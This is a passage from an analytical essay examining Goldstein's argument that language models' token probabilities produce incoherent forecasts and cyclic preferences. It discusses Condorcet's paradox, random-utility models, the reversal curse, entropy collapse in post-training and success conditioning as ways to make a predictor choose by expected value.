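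### Forecasts

Asking the model for probabilities would avoid the conflict if it output its own credences of .4, .4 and .8, but it may not do so. The system selects text such as "30%" in the same way as it selects "yes" or "no", so the number in the output can differ from the token probability of "yes". Hofweber and colleagues draw a similar distinction between being 99 per cent confident that Paris is in France and believing that there is a 99 per cent chance that it is.

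Goldstein imagines a model that divides its probability among three hypotheses about how likely A and B are. A and B are again incompatible, and each hypothesis obeys the probability axioms.

| | Weight | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis P1 | .4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Hypothesis P2 | .3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Hypothesis P3 | .3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Most likely answer | | 30% | 40% | 30% |
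| Weighted average | | 21% | 25% | 46% |

When someone asks how likely A is, the model gives "30%" a probability of .4 and "10%" and "20%" a probability of .3 each, so the greedy answer is 30%. For B, the greedy answer is 40%. P2 and P3 both give 30% for "A or B", so "30%" has a probability of .6 and is more likely than "70%". The model's greedy answers therefore rate "A or B" as less likely than B alone, although "A or B" is true whenever B is.

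Goldstein turns these forecasts into bets with an imaginary casino. In the prompt, Goldstein describes tickets that pay $100 if a given proposition is true, asks for the price at which the model would be indifferent between buying and selling one, and tells it to value every extra dollar equally. If the model's token probabilities for these prices match those for its forecasts, it will buy a ticket on A for $30 and a ticket on B for $40, and sell the casino a ticket on "A or B" for $30.

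| | A is true | B is true | Neither is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model buys tickets on A and B | −$70 | −$70 | −$70 |
| Model sells a ticket on "A or B" | +$30 | +$30 | +$30 |
| Model collects on its tickets | +$100 | +$100 | $0 |
| Model pays the casino | −$100 | −$100 | $0 |
| Total | −$40 | −$40 | −$40 |

The model loses $40 in every case. The casino doesn't need to know anything about A or B, because the model's prices are enough.

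Goldstein compares the model with a person who has credences of .4, .3 and .3 that P1, P2 and P3 give the objective chances. According to a rule that David Lewis named the Principal Principle, this person's credence in A should be the average of the possible chances, weighted by their credence in each hypothesis, which is .4 × 30% + .3 × 10% + .3 × 20% = 21%. The same calculation gives 25% for B and 46% for "A or B". At the corresponding prices, the separate tickets on A and B cost $46 together, and the ticket on "A or B" sells for $46, so the casino gains nothing.

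A weighted average of probability functions is always a probability function, whatever the weights. Each hypothesis gives "A or B" the sum of its figures for A and B, so the averages add up too. The averages also lie between 0 and 1, and a tautology has an average of 1 because its probability is 1 under every hypothesis. The most likely answers may not form a probability function, because they can come from different hypotheses. Here the figures for A and B come from P1, while the figure for "A or B" comes from P2 and P3. The medians don't add up either, since they are 20% for A, 20% for B and 30% for "A or B".

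The forecasts conflict because the model in the example reports the most likely figure, where a coherent forecaster would report the average. The model can never give the coherent forecast for A, because "21%" is not among its possible answers. That 21% is an expected value, the average of an unknown chance, but it is also a valid probability. So the conflict does not depend on the difference between adding probabilities and averaging values, which Goldstein, citing Lewis, offers as part of the explanation.

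If the system samples one answer to each question, the three forecasts are coherent only about 17% of the time. But if someone asks each question many times and averages the replies, the averages will approach 21%, 25% and 46%.

#### Conditions for incoherent forecasts

In a footnote, Goldstein gives conditions under which greedy forecasts must be incoherent. The most likely hypothesis has a weight below .5. The remaining hypotheses differ from one another in the probabilities they assign to A and to B, but they all assign the same probability to "A or B", and the most likely hypothesis assigns it a different one.

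If one hypothesis has a weight above .5, its figure is always the most likely answer. All the greedy forecasts then come from a single probability function, so they are coherent. They may be coherent even when no hypothesis has a majority. For example, if P3 gave 20% for A, 30% for B and 50% for "A or B", no two hypotheses would give the same figure for any of the three propositions, so the greedy answers would be P1's figures of 30%, 40% and 70%. The original example depends on P2 and P3 agreeing about "A or B". Such agreement is probably common if a model usually answers in round numbers, but semantic coherence and uncertainty do not guarantee it.

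Goldstein has another way to produce a conflict when the hypotheses all disagree. With the altered P3, the model's greedy answer is that "A or B" is 70% likely. But if someone asks whether that likelihood is either 30% or 50%, "yes" has a probability of .6, so the greedy answer is "yes". This method works whenever the most likely hypothesis has a weight below .5. However, it requires a yes-or-no question, so anyone who thinks a rational speaker may give inconsistent best guesses can accept this conflict too.

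Greedy forecasts always obey some of the rules of probability. Under each hypothesis, the probabilities of A and not-A add up to 100%, so the most likely answers about A and not-A also add up to 100%, apart from ties. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro, asked in separate chats, gave a 50% chance that a Democrat would win the 2028 US presidential election and a 55% chance that someone else would. Greedy selection from semantically coherent probabilities could not have produced those two numbers, so the cause must be something else, such as sampling or a failure of semantic coherence.

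### Choices between actions

Goldstein considers incoherent choices more serious than incoherent statements, because the theories that allow people to assert their best guesses do not cover how to act. In the main example, a model must choose between each pair of three actions, A, B and C, in a separate conversation. Goldstein supposes that its token probabilities reflect four possible preference orderings.

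| Ordering, best to worst | Probability | A over B? | B over C? | C over A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | .4 | Yes | Yes | No |
| B, C, A | .2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| C, A, B | .2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| C, B, A | .2 | No | No | Yes |
| Total probability of "yes" | | .6 | .6 | .6 |

At one point, Goldstein mistakenly gives the orderings that rank A above B a total probability of .8. The correct total is .6, which is also the probability Goldstein gives to the answer "A".

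Under greedy selection, the model chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, even though every ordering in the table is transitive. If it will pay a dollar for each swap it favours, a trader can exploit it the way the corrupt dean exploited the candidate.

If the system samples each answer independently, it produces this cycle with probability .6³ = .216 and the reverse cycle with probability .4³ = .064. The total chance of a cycle is therefore .28.

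Goldstein also claims that a sampling model is open to a money pump whenever it gives some probability to two different orderings. This is right if a trader can repeat an offer, because a model that sometimes ranks A above B and sometimes B above A may pay to swap B for A and later pay to swap back. But Goldstein describes a cycle of three options, and two orderings are not always enough to produce one. Suppose the only possible orderings are A > B > C and B > A > C. Both put C last, so the model never chooses C over A or B, and its three pairwise choices are transitive whichever ordering it samples for each.

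### Condorcet's paradox

In 1785 Nicolas de Condorcet pointed out that a majority can have circular preferences even when no individual voter does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives the standard example. One third of a group ranks three options in the order x, y, z, another third ranks them y, z, x, and the last third ranks them z, x, y. Two thirds of the group then prefer x to y, two thirds prefer y to z, and two thirds prefer z to x.

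Greedy selection from Goldstein's probabilities works like a majority vote. If four of ten voters rank the actions ABC, two rank them BCA, two CAB, and two CBA, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by six votes to four.

The yes-or-no example has the same structure. Suppose four voters expect Ann to win, four expect Bob to win and two expect someone else to win. Majorities say that Ann will not win, that Bob will not win, and that one of them will, though none of the ten would give all three answers.

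An agent that was unsure how good the actions were could instead average their possible utilities, as the person with uncertain chances did. Suppose an action's utility is 2 if it comes first in the correct ordering, 1 if it comes second and 0 if it comes last. The average for A is .4 × 2 + .2 × 0 + .2 × 1 + .2 × 0 = 1. The averages for B and C are also 1, so the agent is indifferent between all three and has no reason to pay for a swap. Averaging can never produce a cycle, because it gives each action a single number.

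This scoring method is called the Borda count, after Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda. As the Encyclopedia explains, it avoids Condorcet's paradox but violates the condition that a group's ranking of two options should depend only on how its members rank those two. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method for combining people's rankings of three or more options satisfies both this condition and four others that also seem plausible.

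A system that answers each question about a pair using only the share of the probability on each side automatically satisfies that condition, so a different selection rule of the same kind would not help. If Condorcet's three orderings each have probability 1/3, the token probabilities are 2/3 for x over y, 2/3 for y over z and 2/3 for z over x. A fixed rule that uses only these numbers and treats the options alike must favour the likelier answer every time, favour the less likely answer every time, or be indifferent every time. The first two policies both produce a cycle.

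The economist Amartya Sen took Arrow's theorem to show that good collective decisions need more information than rankings provide, such as comparisons of how much people gain or lose. Expected value also depends on the sizes of the gaps between utilities, as in the umbrella example. If the middle action in each of Goldstein's orderings had a utility of 1.5 instead of 1, the averages would be 1.1 for A, 1.3 for B and 1.1 for C, so the agent should choose B. The probabilities of the pairwise answers would still be .6, because they depend only on the order of the actions. The difference between probability and expected value does matter here, because those probabilities measure how likely one action is to be better than another, not how much better it would be.

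### When greedy choices are transitive

Goldstein writes in the abstract that a model's preferences are "guaranteed to be intransitive". In the body of the paper, Goldstein claims that if a semantically coherent model spreads its probability over enough preference orderings, three of the options will form a cycle. But the number of orderings doesn't determine whether a cycle forms.

If a single ordering has more than half the probability, greedy selection matches that ordering on every pair, so the choices are transitive. This condition fails in Goldstein's example, where the most likely ordering has a probability of only .4.

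Avoiding cycles doesn't require a majority for one ordering, either. An ordering can include at most two of the answers A over B, B over C and C over A, so their probabilities add up to at most 2. In Goldstein's example they add up to 1.8. Three options therefore can't form a cycle if the chosen answer for every pair has a probability above 2/3. Longer cycles are impossible too, because when a model chooses between every pair of options, any longer cycle in its choices includes a cycle of three among the same options. A cycle thus requires at least one choice with a probability of 2/3 or less, whereas yes-or-no answers can be inconsistent even when each is nearly certain, if there are enough of them.

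Greedy choices can also be transitive when the decisions are close, if the orderings are single-peaked. This means that the options lie along a line and each ordering has a favourite point on it, with options getting worse the further they are from that point in either direction. Suppose a model has to choose between low, medium and high heating, and is unsure which temperature is best. It would be odd to rank medium last, since anyone who likes one extreme best will usually prefer medium to the other extreme. The Scottish economist Duncan Black showed that majority voting on single-peaked orderings doesn't produce cycles.

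For example, suppose the model gives these probabilities:

- high, medium, low: .4
- low, medium, high: .35
- medium, high, low: .25

Medium beats high with probability .6, and medium and high each beat low with probability .65. The greedy choices produce the ordering medium, high, low, even though no ordering has a majority. Goldstein's orderings are not single-peaked, because A, B and C each come last in at least one of them.

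A model can spread its probability widely and still meet this condition. For example, ten options along a line have 512 single-peaked orderings. A model could give some probability to all of them and, apart from exact ties, never choose in a circle.

Without such structure, cycles are possible but far from universal. If someone picked the probabilities of the six orderings of three options at random, with every combination equally likely, greedy selection would produce a cycle one time in sixteen. Real models don't get their probabilities this way, so this figure is a poor guide to how often they would produce cycles. An agent also faces far more than three options, and a trader needs to find only one cycle to exploit the agent. Goldstein accepts that how often a model chooses incoherently depends on how uncertain it is and on whether the orderings it considers largely agree.

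The examples show that semantically coherent token probabilities can lead to incoherent forecasts and choices, but not that they always do. To reach the stronger conclusion, Goldstein needs the further claim that training models to match the variety of human text will keep their probabilities spread over conflicting answers, including answers about what is likely and what to choose.

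## Whether the argument's premises hold for real models

Goldstein's examples describe invented models, so they apply to real models only if the two are alike. The invented models answer each question in a separate conversation, have semantically coherent token probabilities and spread those probabilities over rival answers. These features depend mostly on how developers train language models and how people use them, and little on the models' architecture. Goldstein also assumes that an ideally rational agent would not vary its choices at random.

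### Answers within one conversation

An earlier answer can affect a later one only if it is in the model's context. This follows from the architecture, but users and developers decide which questions share a context. Goldstein keeps the questions in separate contexts, as several forecasting systems do, and accepts that a model could in principle be coherent within one conversation. If A and B are mutually exclusive and the context already contains the answers 30% for A and 40% for B, a good model will give almost all its probability to the answer 70% for "A or B".

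In the forecasting example, suppose that each answer the model gives rules out the hypotheses inconsistent with it. If someone asks about A first, the greedy answer is 30%, which is consistent only with P1. The model then follows P1 and answers 40% for B and 70% for "A or B". These forecasts are coherent. But if someone asks about "A or B" first, the greedy answer is 30%, which rules out P1. The model's forecasts will again be coherent, but its forecast for "A or B" is now 30% instead of 70%.

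The order of the questions can change the model's preferences in the same way. If the first choice is between A and B, the model picks A, which leaves only the orderings ABC and CAB. ABC is now twice as likely as CAB, so the model then picks B over C and A over C. If the first choice is between A and C, it picks C, and all the remaining orderings put C above A. A trader can no longer get the model to trade in a circle, but whoever asks the questions can influence which ranking it adopts.

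Sampling removes this bias. If the system samples each answer conditional on its earlier ones, it produces the ordering ABC 40 per cent of the time and each of the other three orderings 20 per cent of the time, whatever the order of the questions. Sampling from Goldstein's probabilities therefore always produces a transitive ranking within one conversation, but it produces a cycle 28 per cent of the time across separate conversations.

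Goldstein compares a model in a single conversation with a resolute chooser, someone who sticks to an earlier choice even when their current preferences favour something else. Suppose such a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Having chosen A over B and B over C, they will choose A over C despite preferring C. They never complete the cycle, but their preferences are still circular. Similarly, a model's first answers might give it coherent preferences for the rest of the conversation, or they might merely override incoherent ones. The choices would be the same either way, and Goldstein leaves open which is happening.

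Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, compared separate and shared contexts in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. They asked the model for the probabilities of 14 overlapping events, such as a stock's return falling within a certain range the next day. Its forecasts were often incoherent when it answered each question in a separate session, but the incoherence almost disappeared when it answered all 14 in a single query. Asking about just an event and its complement together also reduced incoherence, but asking together about events with a weaker logical connection increased it.

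Andrews and Sarkar used separate sessions as their standard method because many users ask questions that way. A company's model may talk to thousands of people at once, and a bookmaker could open several conversations with it, so the premise is realistic for many uses. But if a developer saved the model's answers and added the relevant ones to each new context, the model would no longer meet Goldstein's condition.

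### The price of giving up semantic coherence

A language model's architecture does not guarantee that its probabilities are consistent with the meanings of sentences. *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* illustrates this with a language of four sentences: p, not-p, q, and "p or not-p". A distribution over these sentences could give p and q a probability of 1/4 each and not-p a probability of 0. That leaves only 1/2 for "p or not-p", which should have probability 1 because it is a tautology. Comparing "yes" with "no" after each question, as Goldstein does, avoids this problem. But the model still has a separate distribution for every question, and nothing in its design ensures that those distributions are consistent with each other.

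Goldstein expects training to push them into agreement, because people who accept A usually accept "A or B" too, and a model that ignored this would predict their writing less well. To show the tradeoff, he describes a model that gives up semantic coherence to make its greedy answers consistent. It treats some questions as primary and answers them as before, then adjusts its probabilities for the remaining, secondary questions to fit.

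In the election example, "Will Ann win?" and "Will Bob win?" could be primary. The greedy answer to each is still "no", with a probability of .6. "Will Ann or Bob win?" is secondary, so the model must raise the probability of "no" from .2 to above .5. Suppose 80 per cent of the answers to this question in the training text are "yes". The average training penalty, using natural logarithms, is as follows.

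| Probability of "no" | Greedy answer | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| .2 | Yes | .50 |
| .51 | No | .71 |
| .99 | No | 3.69 |
| 1 | No | Infinite |

Even the smallest adjustment raises the penalty by about 40 per cent. Adjusting all the way to 1 makes the penalty infinite, because the model would then assign zero probability to an answer that does occur.

The same method loses much less accuracy when it removes a cycle of preferences. If the choices between A and B and between B and C are primary in Goldstein's example, the model has to raise the probability of choosing A over C from .4 to .51, which increases the average penalty from .673 to .697, or by less than 4 per cent. For a single cycle of three, the increase never has to be much more than 10 per cent, because at least one answer in the cycle has a probability of 2/3 or less, and the model can reverse that one. The loss of accuracy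 is therefore a strong objection to the method for yes-or-no questions about facts, but a weak one for choices between actions, which Goldstein considers the more serious case.

The method would also be hard to put into practice. Reversing one answer may create a new cycle with other options, and Goldstein leaves open whether any procedure could make all of a model's answers consistent in a rich language. Treating short sentences as primary and long ones as secondary would not be enough, because equally simple sentences can constrain each other. If exactly one of A, B and C is true and the model rejects A and B, it must accept C. The method also relies on greedy selection. Under sampling, the model would still answer "yes" to "Will Ann win?" in 40 per cent of conversations, and its answer about "Ann or Bob" in a separate conversation could not depend on which answer it had given.

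Accurate prediction can conflict with semantic coherence, because the wording of a question can be evidence about who will answer it. Suppose "Will Ann win?" appears mostly on a forum for her supporters, where 70 per cent of the replies are "yes". "Will Ann lose?" appears mostly on her opponents' forum, where 60 per cent are "yes". The best predictor of this text gives "yes" a probability of .7 after the first question and .6 after the second. These add up to 1.3, but semantic coherence requires them to add up to 1.

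It is also unclear whether a pure predictor should be semantically coherent. Hofweber and colleagues argue that the internal states of a purely pretrained model function to match text, and that truth becomes a standard for them only if developers train for it, for instance by rewarding truthful answers. On this view, the rules of rational belief may not apply to a pure predictor at all.

#### The reversal curse

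Goldstein's main example of a failure of semantic coherence, about Valentina Tereshkova, is a case of the reversal curse, which Berglund and colleagues described in 2023. Training a model on a sentence in which her name comes before "the first woman to travel to space" makes that description more probable after her name, but does not directly make her name more probable after the description.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) has since defined the problem more carefully, pointing out that swapping the two halves of a sentence produces a fair test only if the original fact supports the reversed answer. "Tereshkova is an engineer", for instance, gives a model no particular reason to answer "Tereshkova" when asked to name an engineer.

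Researchers have also found several ways to reduce the reversal curse. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025) lists reordering parts of the training sentences, using a language model to write reversed versions of them, and changing the training objective so that it works in both directions. Masked diffusion models, which learn to fill in hidden words anywhere in a text, are less affected than next-word predictors. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proposes a remedy for next-word predictors. But according to the 2025 paper, the curse still affects every method of changing individual facts in a trained model.

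The reversal curse concerns facts that a model has failed to connect. We can test more directly whether its answers depend on meaning by describing the same event in two ways and asking for a probability each time. *From Prompts to Posteriors* calls this a test of extensionality. If a model prices a ticket that pays $100 if an event happens at $40 under one description and $45 under another, a bookmaker can buy from it at $40, sell to it at $45 and keep $5 whether or not the event happens. Giving both descriptions the same probability is a basic requirement for coherence, because bets pay out on events and the axioms cannot constrain probabilities that belong only to descriptions.

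A model that fails this test does not meet Goldstein's condition, but it is still incoherent. Departures from semantic coherence help only if they make the model's answers fit together, as they do in the method with primary and secondary questions. Ordinary mistakes about meaning don't tend to do this.

### Whether probability stays spread out

Goldstein gives two reasons why training should leave a model uncertain between rival answers. The first is regularisation, which discourages the model from fitting its training data too closely and, according to Goldstein, penalises extreme predictions. The second is that people write different things about what is likely and what to choose, so a model that predicts their writing well must give some probability to each answer.

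Regularisation is a weak reason to expect incoherence, because coherence does not require extreme probabilities. Greedy forecasts are coherent if one hypothesis has a weight above .5, and greedy choices cannot form a cycle if every chosen answer has a probability above 2/3. A penalty on probabilities close to 1 could leave a model well above both thresholds. Developers also choose to use regularisation and can change it.

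The variety of human writing is a better reason, at least for a pretrained model that answers immediately. But the training penalty is lowest when the model matches the variety that remains given the context. After "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?" and the word "Charles", little variety remains, so the model should give "Darwin" a probability close to 1.

A forecast can become just as predictable if the model writes out its reasoning first. Suppose it lists the three hypotheses about A and works out their weighted average, 21%. People who write out a calculation like this nearly always report its result, so a good predictor now gives "21%" a probability near 1, even though it is still uncertain about A. If the model does the same for B and for "A or B", its forecasts are coherent even if each comes from a separate conversation.

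Goldstein considers a similar possibility, in which an early layer of the network is uncertain about the chances and a later layer is certain of their average. He replies that this goes against the spirit of next-word prediction, because human writing about likelihood is as varied as writing about anything else. That reply is reasonable for a model that gives the number without first writing out a calculation. It does not apply once the calculation is in the context, because the text that follows a calculation is much less varied.

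#### Reasoning before answering

There is a complication, however. A model can be almost certain of its answer after reasoning and still give different answers in different conversations, because the reasoning itself may vary. The overall probability of an answer is an average over all the reasoning the model might produce:

P(answer) = the sum, over every possible line of reasoning, of P(reasoning) × P(answer | reasoning)

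If a model reasons its way to A in 60% of conversations and to B in the other 40%, each answer may have a probability near 1 by the time the model writes it. But the probability of getting A in a new conversation is still only 60%. When a model makes forecasts, the weights it uses might also vary between questions. If it uses weights of .4, .3 and .3 for A and for B, but .5, .25 and .25 for "A or B", it will report 21%, 25% and 50%. The last figure should be 46%, the sum of the first two.

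*Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues, 2026) measures how these probabilities change as a model reasons. The researchers stopped a piece of reasoning at several points, had the model continue many times from each, and recorded how often it reached each final answer. In one example, 12 was the most likely answer at first, but probability moved to 18 as the reasoning went on. They also calculated the effective number of possible answers, which is 1 when a single answer has all the probability. For Goldstein's weights of .4, .3 and .3, it would be 2.97. Across sixteen models and four sets of questions, the most accurate combinations of model and task had a lower effective number of answers than average.

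Two other papers describe how a model's probabilities become concentrated on fewer options as it approaches its answer. *How Chain-of-Thought Works?* (2025) found that when models reason step by step, they concentrate their probability on fewer words around the phrase "answer is". *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) studied models that answer questions about images. When a model reasoned and answered a second time with its first attempt still in the context, the probability of its answer rose to almost 1. The answer could still be wrong. On one set of questions, reasoning that mentioned the chosen answer more often tended to make the model more confident of it, even when it was incorrect.

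#### Training after pretraining

Later training can also narrow the answers a model gives across conversations. Pretraining pushes a model to match how often each answer occurs, but in reinforcement learning the average score is highest when the best-scoring answer has all the probability, unless developers add something that discourages this. Researchers measure the narrowing with entropy, which is high when probability is spread evenly over many words and zero when one word has all of it. They call a large fall in entropy during training "entropy collapse".

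*No Free Lunch* (2025) reports a formula that Cui and colleagues fitted to such training runs:

R = −a × exp(H) + b

R is the model's performance, H is its entropy, and a and b are constants for the run. Performance improves as entropy falls, but cannot exceed b − a, the value it reaches when the entropy is zero. If this were a general law, better models would necessarily have more concentrated probabilities.

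Entropy collapse does not seem to be a necessary result of reinforcement learning. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on problems with checkable answers. With ordinary settings, its entropy collapsed. When they added a reward for entropy whenever it fell below its starting level, it stayed near that level, and the model did better on a mathematics competition than the one whose entropy had collapsed. They could also increase entropy by relaxing a limit on how much one training step can raise a word's probability, because this let unusual words in successful answers become more probable. Training with ordinary settings also made the model overconfident, because it raised the probabilities of both right and wrong answers and narrowed the gap between them.

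Reinforcement learning is not always the main cause of the narrowing. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers have published versions from every stage of training. They generated 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. One line of models had learned to reason by imitating examples from two other models, and this stage alone removed 62 per cent of the pretrained model's diversity. Reinforcement learning later restored a little of it. Models that went directly from pretraining to reinforcement learning kept 93 per cent. When Karouzos and colleagues stopped the reasoning models from reasoning before they answered, accuracy fell but diversity did not recover, so the narrowing in these models came from what they had learned rather than from the reasoning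 they wrote out each time.

The loss of diversity was also less complete than the figures suggest. On a set of questions about contested values, the reasoning model's answers lost 78 per cent of their diversity but still contradicted one another. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the model was expressing different points of view or was inconsistent. Such contradictions matter more for Goldstein's argument than variety in wording, since a model could phrase its answer in many ways and still always choose the same option.

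So the spread of a model's probabilities depends on its training, but concentrating them is not enough to make its answers coherent. Suppose further training raises the three probabilities in Goldstein's preference example from .6 to .9. The chance that the system chooses A over B, B over C and C over A in three separate conversations then rises from .216 to .729. To avoid this, training would have to favour one whole ordering instead of the more popular answer to each question. Probabilities of .9 for all three answers could not be semantically coherent, because no ordering contains more than two of the three answers.

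Real models can have this problem too. Andrews and Sarkar put each question to GPT-OSS-120B five times, and 95 per cent of its answers were the same every time, so random variation explains little of its incoherence. If a model gives nearly the same answer each time to each of a few related questions, and those answers conflict, its probabilities probably do not come from one coherent view of the events.

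### Random choices from transitive preferences

Goldstein treats a language model that sometimes chooses A over B and sometimes B over A as irrational. People often do this too. Random-utility models, which Henry Block and Jacob Marschak studied in 1960, describe a person whose preferences vary from one occasion to the next and who always chooses what they like best at the time. The person's preferences can be transitive on every occasion even if their choices, taken together, look circular.

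Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, describe an academic who meets a student three times a week. She teaches in a different building each day and always picks the nearer of two meeting places. Over many weeks, she chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two thirds of the time. The student suspects that the academic's preferences are circular, but preferences based on distance from wherever she is that day cannot be.

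To test for this kind of explanation, Regenwetter and colleagues use the triangle inequality:

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

The inequality holds because every transitive ordering that puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C. If the first two preferences each have a probability of .9, they must occur together in at least .8 of the orderings, so A must be chosen over C at least 80 per cent of the time. Someone who chose A over C only 70 per cent of the time would break the inequality, since .9 + .9 − .7 = 1.1, which is more than 1. No mixture of transitive orderings could produce these choices, even though they look sensible because A usually beats B, B usually beats C and A usually beats C.

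Goldstein's example passes the test, because .6 + .6 − .4 = .8. Rearranging A, B and C in the formula never gives more than .8. For up to five options, choice probabilities that satisfy every such inequality can always come from a mixture of transitive orderings. Here we already know the mixture, because Goldstein constructed the probabilities from one.

The model of random choice that the psychologist Duncan Luce published in 1959 rules out this pattern. It gives each option a positive weight, and the probability of choosing A over B is A's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. If A beats B with probability .6 and B beats C with probability .6, the weights must be in the ratio 9 : 6 : 4. A then beats C with probability 9/13, or about .69, rather than the .4 in Goldstein's example. A language model that chose by Luce's rule would sometimes contradict itself, but its most frequent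 choices would never form a cycle.

#### Evidence from human choices

The evidence that people have circular preferences is weaker than many psychologists once thought. In a 1969 experiment, Amos Tversky had eight people choose repeatedly between pairs of gambles. Some chose A over B, B over C and C over A, each more than half the time, and Tversky concluded that their preferences were circular. But counting someone's most frequent choices is like taking a majority vote among their preferences on different occasions. The result can be circular even if their preferences never were on any single occasion, which is Condorcet's paradox. A later analysis with better statistics found that only one of Tversky's cases was significant, even by his own standard.

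Regenwetter and colleagues tested whether 107 sets of choices from groups of people satisfied the triangle inequality and related conditions. Twelve sets violated them, but only four of those violations were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce.

Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, contrasts this approach with one in which a person has a single true set of preferences during a block of choices and makes random errors. The difference matters for rationality because choices made in error are mistakes by the person's own standards, whereas choices that vary because preferences vary may each be right at the time.

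#### Whether a model may choose at random

A language model that samples from semantically coherent probabilities fits the mixture model exactly, because it chooses A over B with a probability equal to the total probability of the orderings that rank A higher. Greedy selection does not fit, because it turns each .6 into a 1. The left side of the triangle inequality then becomes 1 + 1 − 0 = 2, which violates it. Random-utility models therefore cannot be used to defend a greedy model whose choices always form a cycle.

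Cases in which people reasonably change their preferences offer only a partial defence of a model that samples its answers. An academic might change her mind about where to meet because a different place is nearer each day. If she paid a dollar to move each meeting, she would get a shorter walk for her money. A model that pays to swap B for A in one conversation and A for B in the next may have no such reason to switch, because nothing about the options has changed.

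Still, random choice is not always irrational, because an agent that is indifferent between options can pick any of them. If the utilities in Goldstein's example are evenly spaced, all three actions have the same expected utility, and an ideally rational agent could choose among them at random. Goldstein's prompt does not let the model say that it is indifferent. Regenwetter and colleagues criticize many experiments on people for the same reason, and warn that apparent cycles are especially common when people choose each option about half the time.

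An agent that is indifferent between A and B would choose at random if both were free, but would not pay a dollar to exchange one for the other, so payment separates harmless variation from the kind that loses money. If one option has a higher expected utility, an ideally rational agent never chooses the other. A sampling model that sometimes does so is not ideally rational, even if every ordering it draws on is transitive. This failure depends on how the system selects its outputs, so it does not follow from next-word prediction alone. In a footnote, Goldstein mentions a rule related to Luce's in which options with higher expected value are more likely to be chosen, but leaves open whether language models follow it.

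## How a predictive model can be made to choose by value

A pure predictor reproduces the choices in its training data, good or bad. Suppose that people facing a problem chose act a 90 per cent of the time and act b 10 per cent of the time, and that a succeeded in 50 per cent of the cases where it was chosen and b in 90 per cent. A model that predicts these choices well assigns probability .9 to a, so greedy selection always picks a. But if success is worth 1 and failure 0, b is the better choice, because its expected value is .9 and that of a is .5.

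Goldstein holds that this mismatch cannot be overcome, but developers can change which text is most likely by conditioning the model on success or rewarding it for good choices. They can also have it supply the probabilities and utilities for a separate calculation of expected utility.

### Conditioning on success

Conditioning on success means asking which act the people who succeeded had chosen. By Bayes' rule,

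P(act | success) = P(act) × P(success | act) / P(success)

For a, the product on the right is .9 × .5 = .45, and for b it is .1 × .9 = .09. The overall success rate is the sum, .54, so a has a probability of .83 given success and b has .17. Greedy selection still picks a, because so many more people tried it.

Language model developers do something similar when they have a model write many answers, keep the successful ones and train the model to imitate them. Russo (2026) proves in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that exact imitation of successes never lowers the success rate. In the example, sampling from the new probabilities succeeds about 57 per cent of the time, up from 54.

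Russo also shows that, for a single decision, the method gives the highest success rate of any policy within a certain distance of the original. The distance is the average squared proportional change in the acts' probabilities, weighted by their original probabilities. Here a's probability falls by 7.4 per cent and b's rises by 66.7 per cent, so the distance is .9 × .074² + .1 × .667², or about .049. The success rate also rises by about 4.9 per cent, and Russo proves that this proportional rise always equals the distance for a single decision. Shifting probability to an act that was rare before adds a lot to the distance.

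How far the policy moves depends on how much the acts' success rates differ, not on a limit the developer chooses. When the rates are nearly equal, the policy barely changes. In one of Russo's examples, a policy is equally likely to choose either of two acts, which succeed with probabilities .495 and .505. Conditioning on success raises the policy's success rate from .5 to only .50005. Greedy selection would then pick the better act every time, but only because the two acts started out equally likely.

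### Cancelling the original probabilities

Dividing by each act's original probability removes the effect of its popularity:

P(act | success) / P(act) = P(success | act) / P(success)

This ratio is .93 for a and 1.67 for b. Since P(success) is the same for both, the ratio ranks the acts by expected value. A predictor can supply both probabilities on the left, one with success in its context and one without. The method is least reliable for rare acts, because a small error in a tiny probability changes the ratio a lot. If the model gives an act a probability of .0005 when the correct figure is .001, the ratio doubles.

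*Generative Value Classifier* (2026) describes a related way to learn values. Its model estimates how likely an act is given each possible return, the total reward that follows the act. It then converts these likelihoods into a probability for each return given the act. The mean of that distribution is the act's expected value. So a model of which acts go with which returns can contain the information needed to choose by value, even if the act it rates most likely is not the best one.

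Failures are informative too. In the example, a accounts for 98 per cent of the failures and b for 2 per cent. Act b's share of the successes is therefore nearly eight times its share of the failures, while a's share of the successes is smaller than its share of the failures. Comparing each act's two shares cancels the original probabilities, just as division does.

Sarangi and Sinha (2026), in *Learning from Failures*, analyse training a model to imitate successes while also making successful acts more probable than failed ones by a set margin. They prove that, for single decisions, this does at least as well as imitation alone if the margin and the weight on imitation are large enough. They also construct a multi-step problem in which imitation alone does better whatever the settings.

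Another remedy is to condition repeatedly, starting each round from the last round's probabilities. In the example, b's probability rises from .10 to .17, .26, .39 and then .54, so greedy selection picks b after four rounds. After ten rounds, b's probability is .98. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2021) proved that a method of this kind reaches the best policy in the limit, provided the model can represent every policy exactly. Conditioning cannot raise a probability of zero, and *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that the proof also assumes every act has some probability at the start.

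### Asking for a high return

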